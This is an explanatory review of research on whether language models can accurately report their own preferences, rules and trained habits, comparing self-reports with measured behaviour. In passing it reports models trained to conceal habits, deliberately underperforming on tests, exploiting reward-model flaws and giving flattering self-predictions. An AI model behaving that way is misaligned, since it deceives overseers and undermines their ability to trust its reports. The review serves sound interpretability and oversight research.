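Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such a case in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters and gave each one a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and the character picked the option with the higher weighted sum.

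They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all. Each example asked the model to imagine being the character, described two options and gave the character's pick. The weights themselves never appeared in the training text. The test then had three steps:

1. Each model made 50 new decisions for each character. The researchers fitted a formula to these decisions to estimate the weights the model was now using, which correlated with the random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.
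2. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to imagine deciding as the character, but to report only how heavily it weighted each attribute. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers.
3. They compared the reported weights with the weights in use.

The correlation was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't see their earlier choices when they gave their reports, so they couldn't have inferred the weights from those choices.

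Random weights matter because common sense can't predict them. Most people like high ceilings, so a model that guessed this about an ordinary buyer would usually be right, but Macbeth was as likely to avoid high ceilings as to want them. The models hadn't copied the random weights perfectly, however, and might have kept some ordinary preferences that a guess would match. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the same questions. The original models' reports had correlations of only .10 and −.01 with the weights that the models trained on those choices were using.

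The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. People choosing homes in the experiments by Morris and colleagues had come close to these correlations without any such practice.

Practice also raised the correlation between reported and fitted weights for 100 new characters whose choices the models had never seen, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights were no longer random. A model deciding which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer relies on general ideas about him, and a different model with the same ideas might have guessed the weights equally well.

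#### What a correlation of .5 leaves open

Reports can reach a correlation of .5 without containing much detail. Suppose a model reported only whether a character liked or disliked each attribute, and was right with probability $p$. For weights spread evenly between −100 and +100, the correlation would be about

$$0.87 \times (2p - 1)$$

This is .54 when $p$ is .81, and .75 when $p$ is .93. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the models could report *how much* an attribute mattered, which a courier needs to know about flowers and metres.

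Someone who used the reported weights to choose for Macbeth would also go wrong fairly often. If the options differ at random, the reader and the model agree on roughly this share of choices:

$$1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{180^\circ}$$

This is about 68% with $r = .54$ and about 77% with $r = .75$, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figures may be a little higher, because five weights can't be estimated exactly from 50 decisions and errors in the estimates may account for some of the mismatch.

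### Self-knowledge or a label learned with the habit

The experiment built on a simpler one by Jan Betley and colleagues. As Plunkett and colleagues describe it, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking risks. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example contained that description. Either the models had some access to the tendency, or learning to take risks had also made them more likely to output "risk-seeking" when asked about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues say the same two explanations could account for their own results.

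Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces such self-descriptions. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to prefer gambles to guaranteed payments, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code. In each model, they used a LoRA correction of rank 1, the smallest possible, in a single layer. When they asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", the answers matched the trained habit 100% of the time for gambling and 85% for coding. A much larger correction, spread over every layer, gave 100% and 82%.

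Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same effect with an even simpler change. They left the weights alone and added one fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the *activations* of one layer, which are the numbers that layer produces as the network processes text. The gambling result comes from earlier work by Atticus Wang and colleagues, and Bozoukov's group extended it to coding. With the best direction for each habit, the self-descriptions were right 100% of the time for gambling and 87% for coding. The two directions had almost nothing in common, and adding the direction for one habit produced the self-description for the other in only 10% to 22% of answers. The training therefore doesn't seem to switch on a general mechanism for self-description.

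These scores measure what the models output about themselves, so they don't show how much gambling or insecure coding the same direction caused. But if one direction does produce both the behaviour and the self-description, a model could name its habit without examining itself. A direction that represents something like "risk" would make the model more likely to pick the gamble and also more likely to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers.

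Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the work by Wang's team. Their model preferred risk only because of an added direction, yet it still described itself correctly. Lindsey thinks this suggests that the description comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism, which responds to the model's internal state.

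*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides separate evidence that some mechanism of this kind exists. The researchers added a direction for a concept such as "bread" and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At one strength, Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of cases, and never when nothing had been added. After the researchers removed a direction involved in refusing requests, it reported one in 63.8% of cases, and in 7.3% when nothing had been added. This suggests that training models to refuse requests can suppress accurate reports. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, the ability appeared after training on preferences and not after fine-tuning on examples. However, a newly inserted concept is very different from a value learned over thousands of examples.

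Asking the altered model about other people could separate the two readings. If the added direction only promotes the word "risk", the model should describe a cautious stranger as a risk-taker too. The reports about Macbeth and Thor are harder to explain with a single direction, because the same direction would have to raise an attribute's reported weight for one character and lower it for another. But the models could have learned 500 separate labels, one for each random weight. They were also reporting on characters they had learned to imitate, so their knowledge may be more like a reader's knowledge of Macbeth than the knowledge without observation that Anscombe ascribed to agents.

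An engineer may care more about whether a self-report can be trusted than about where it comes from. An accurate learned label can go out of date. Baines and colleagues' model, for example, still endorsed its charter after further training had taught it to pick the cheapest ship. A self-report should therefore predict what the model does in new cases better than an outside observer can, since otherwise there is no need to ask the model.

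The models' reports about the 100 characters were more accurate than an observer could be with common sense alone, but less accurate than an observer could be who knew how the researchers generated the training examples. The researchers used a list of random weights, which correlated at .84 and .87 with the weights the trained models used, so anyone with that list could have described the models more accurately than the models' own reports did.

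### Rules that GPT-3 applied but couldn't state

An earlier study, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024), had a much more discouraging result. It introduced ArticulateRules, a collection of tasks in which a model sees strings of five words or numbers, labelled true or false by a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The model then has to label a new string or state the rule.

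They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, until it labelled strings correctly more than 90% of the time for ten of these rules. The strings included some that the researchers had altered, for instance by misspelling the key word, to detect whether the model was using a slightly different rule. They acknowledge that the model might still have been using a rule such as "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where the second word is made up, but the simple rule described its behaviour very well.

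When they asked this model to state the rules in its own words, it got none right in 200 attempts. They then trained it on correct explanations of the other rules and asked again about the one left out. It still scored 0% for seven of the ten rules and above 15% for only one. The model was better at choosing between two written rules, where it beat chance for about half of the rules before this training and for nine of them afterward.

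GPT-3's failure to state the rule may show that it was bad at putting any pattern into words, rather than that it lacked access to its own rules. Each question included 32 labelled strings, from which a careful reader could often have worked out the rule. GPT-3 seems to resemble Ryle's boy, who plays chess correctly but can't state the rules, but the boy might at least be able to describe a pattern he saw on paper.

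Several differences could explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so much better with the characters' weights:

- *The model.* GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. Without fine-tuning, and with examples in the prompt, GPT-4 stated 72% of the rules it was best at applying, compared with 7% for GPT-3. GPT-4 could have inferred these rules from the examples as any reader would, so its score isn't evidence of self-knowledge.
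- *The question.* GPT-4o received a list of attributes and only had to give each a number, while GPT-3 had to find the right concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 also struggled when it could choose between two written rules.
- *The scoring.* A stated rule was right or wrong. Reported weights earned partial credit, and most would have failed if they had needed to be exact.
- *The practice.* GPT-3 saw explanations of only nine rules before facing the tenth. GPT-4o practised on 50 characters before reporting on the others.

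The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each one matters.

### Professed values and actual choices

When researchers teach a model a value by fine-tuning, they can check its self-report against that value. For values that a model already has, they have to compare its statements with its choices. Economists call these *stated* and *revealed* preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in response to general questions with its decisions in detailed scenarios.

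Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, found almost no useful relation between the values models stated and the values shown in their choices. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of named values, and ranked the values by the answers. They then ranked the same values by the actions the models chose in dilemmas about risky AI behaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of −.115 for GPT-4o and −.318 for Claude, so Claude's stated ranking would have predicted its choices slightly better in reverse order.

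The models' stated rankings were also less stable than their choices. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, Claude scored .550 across five wordings of the question about values and .762 for its choices across five common contexts. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at .629 and .692. An unstable ranking can't predict much, so part of the mismatch may come from how the question was worded rather than from a deep conflict between stated values and choices. Someone also has to decide which value each action expresses, and the model may apply a word like "fairness" differently from that person.

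Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, avoided that last problem by asking about the attributes on which the options differed. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extra reasoning. In a typical task, the model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking it, and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni also fitted a weighted sum to each model's earlier choices and used it to work out which attribute most favoured the predicted option.

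The weighted sums predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models were far from choosing at random. The attribute the model named matched the one from the formula in 61.0% of cases. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software problems without extra reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy problems with extra reasoning. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named the replacement.

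Some mismatches occur in cases where the top two attributes are nearly tied. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, and the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Each attribute contributes two points, so neither mattered more. The model's answer differed from the formula's 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

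Freedman and Toni tested which answer was better in 314 cases where the two differed. They deleted one attribute from the description and asked the model to choose again. Deleting the attribute given by the formula changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. An outside observer using the formula thus identified the more influential attribute more often than the model did. However, the observer had thousands of recorded choices to work from, whereas the model had only the problem in front of it.

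All these choices were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work, including that of Gu and his co-authors, arguing that a choice without consequences is closer to a statement than to behaviour. In its experiments, 20 models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences. When choosing among questions, for instance, they preferred to explain concepts and solve technical problems. This similarity makes self-reports harder to interpret, because a model could describe its own preferences correctly just by describing a typical AI model.

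### Training models to report what changed

Researchers have also tried to train models directly to give better self-reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend an earlier method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, to give each a known habit. For example, one copy adds mistakes when asked to correct spelling, and another always recommends the cheapest home. They then train a single small LoRA correction, the *introspection adapter*, that makes every copy describe its own habit. Finally, they attach the adapter to new copies whose habits were not used to train it.

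In a version of the experiment with Qwen3 models, the adapter correctly described new habits 37.7% of the time in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% of the time in one with 14 billion. Without it, models of every size scored below 10%. Accuracy also rose with more varied practice, from 20.5% for adapters trained on one category of habit to 64.4% for those trained on seven. Both findings make it more plausible that GPT-3 failed to state its rules because it was a weak model with too little varied practice.

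The adapter can expose habits that a model has learned to deny. Among 56 models trained to conceal a worrying habit, an automated investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But false reports are common. With the adapter attached, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests mentioned such behaviour in 33.0% of answers, but similar models that didn't underperform also mentioned it in 15.8%. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter often reports habits from its own training that the model doesn't have.

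The team examined a model trained to exploit 52 flaws in the way reward models score answers. The model described 16 of the habits involved with the adapter and two without it. It never described the value behind those habits, which was the aim of getting high scores from reward models. An engineer would most need to know that aim to predict what the model would do in a new situation.

In practice, developers often don't know what habit to look for, because it is a side effect of fine-tuning. A company might fine-tune a model on ordinary customer service and accidentally make it more likely to help criminals. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that developers had shared online. They measured how readily each version and the original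 model complied with 13 kinds of harmful request, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then asked each version whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

The table gives the share of correct answers for versions and kinds of harm that the trained methods had not seen before.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Asking the model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
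| Always giving the commonest answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Outside classifier reading the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Asking the model with the team's new adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The models did worse than random guessing when asked directly. The new adapter helped Qwen3, but for Gemma3 it was barely better than always giving the most common answer. The outside classifier had a higher average score than the adapter on new kinds of harm, for models the classifier had already seen. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of these short answers doesn't show a clear advantage for self-report. Self-report is attractive mainly because a model with an adapter can also describe in writing what changed, which the classifier can't do.

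### Models compared with outside observers

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most direct test of whether self-reports contain information that an observer lacks. The researchers used nine collections of test cases, covering behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. In one, a model answers an exam question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer in each subject. They asked models to predict their own rates and checked whether the predictions were higher where the actual rates were higher. The nine models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they tested with and without written-out reasoning.

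They also put the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and asked other models.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model on itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| Same model on AI agents in general, given the description | .16 |
| Model on itself, given its record in other cases | .19 |
| A different model, given the same record | .28 |
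| Model on itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| Same model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | .35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | .53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself instead of other models did not. When a model was shown the exact questions, its predictions fitted its own behaviour at .27 and other models' behaviour at .25. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the predictions come from a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants, rather than from self-knowledge.

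The last row of the table needs careful reading because, if all models behave alike, their average predicts each of them well and leaves little for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the predictable variation in which exam subjects models find hard is specific to the individual model. On tests of following company policy, that share can reach 97%, yet self-reports were hardly better there. With the exact questions, models' self-predictions did add slightly to what the average of other models could predict. This may reflect a little self-knowledge, or the models may have used information in the questions that the average does not capture.

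The only reliable effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answer more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger, newer models were no better at predicting their own behaviour, although the measurements were too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

These results are compatible with the experiment with Macbeth's weights. Plunkett's team had just trained a preference into the model with thousands of consistent examples, and asked about exactly the attributes in those examples. Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations, which nobody had deliberately taught and which developers often train models to deny having. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's answer to a single prompt is present in its activations while it responds, but its average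 behaviour over hundreds of prompts isn't present in any one response, so the model can't look it up.

They also tried to train self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in those records, but the improvement didn't carry over widely to other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before the training.
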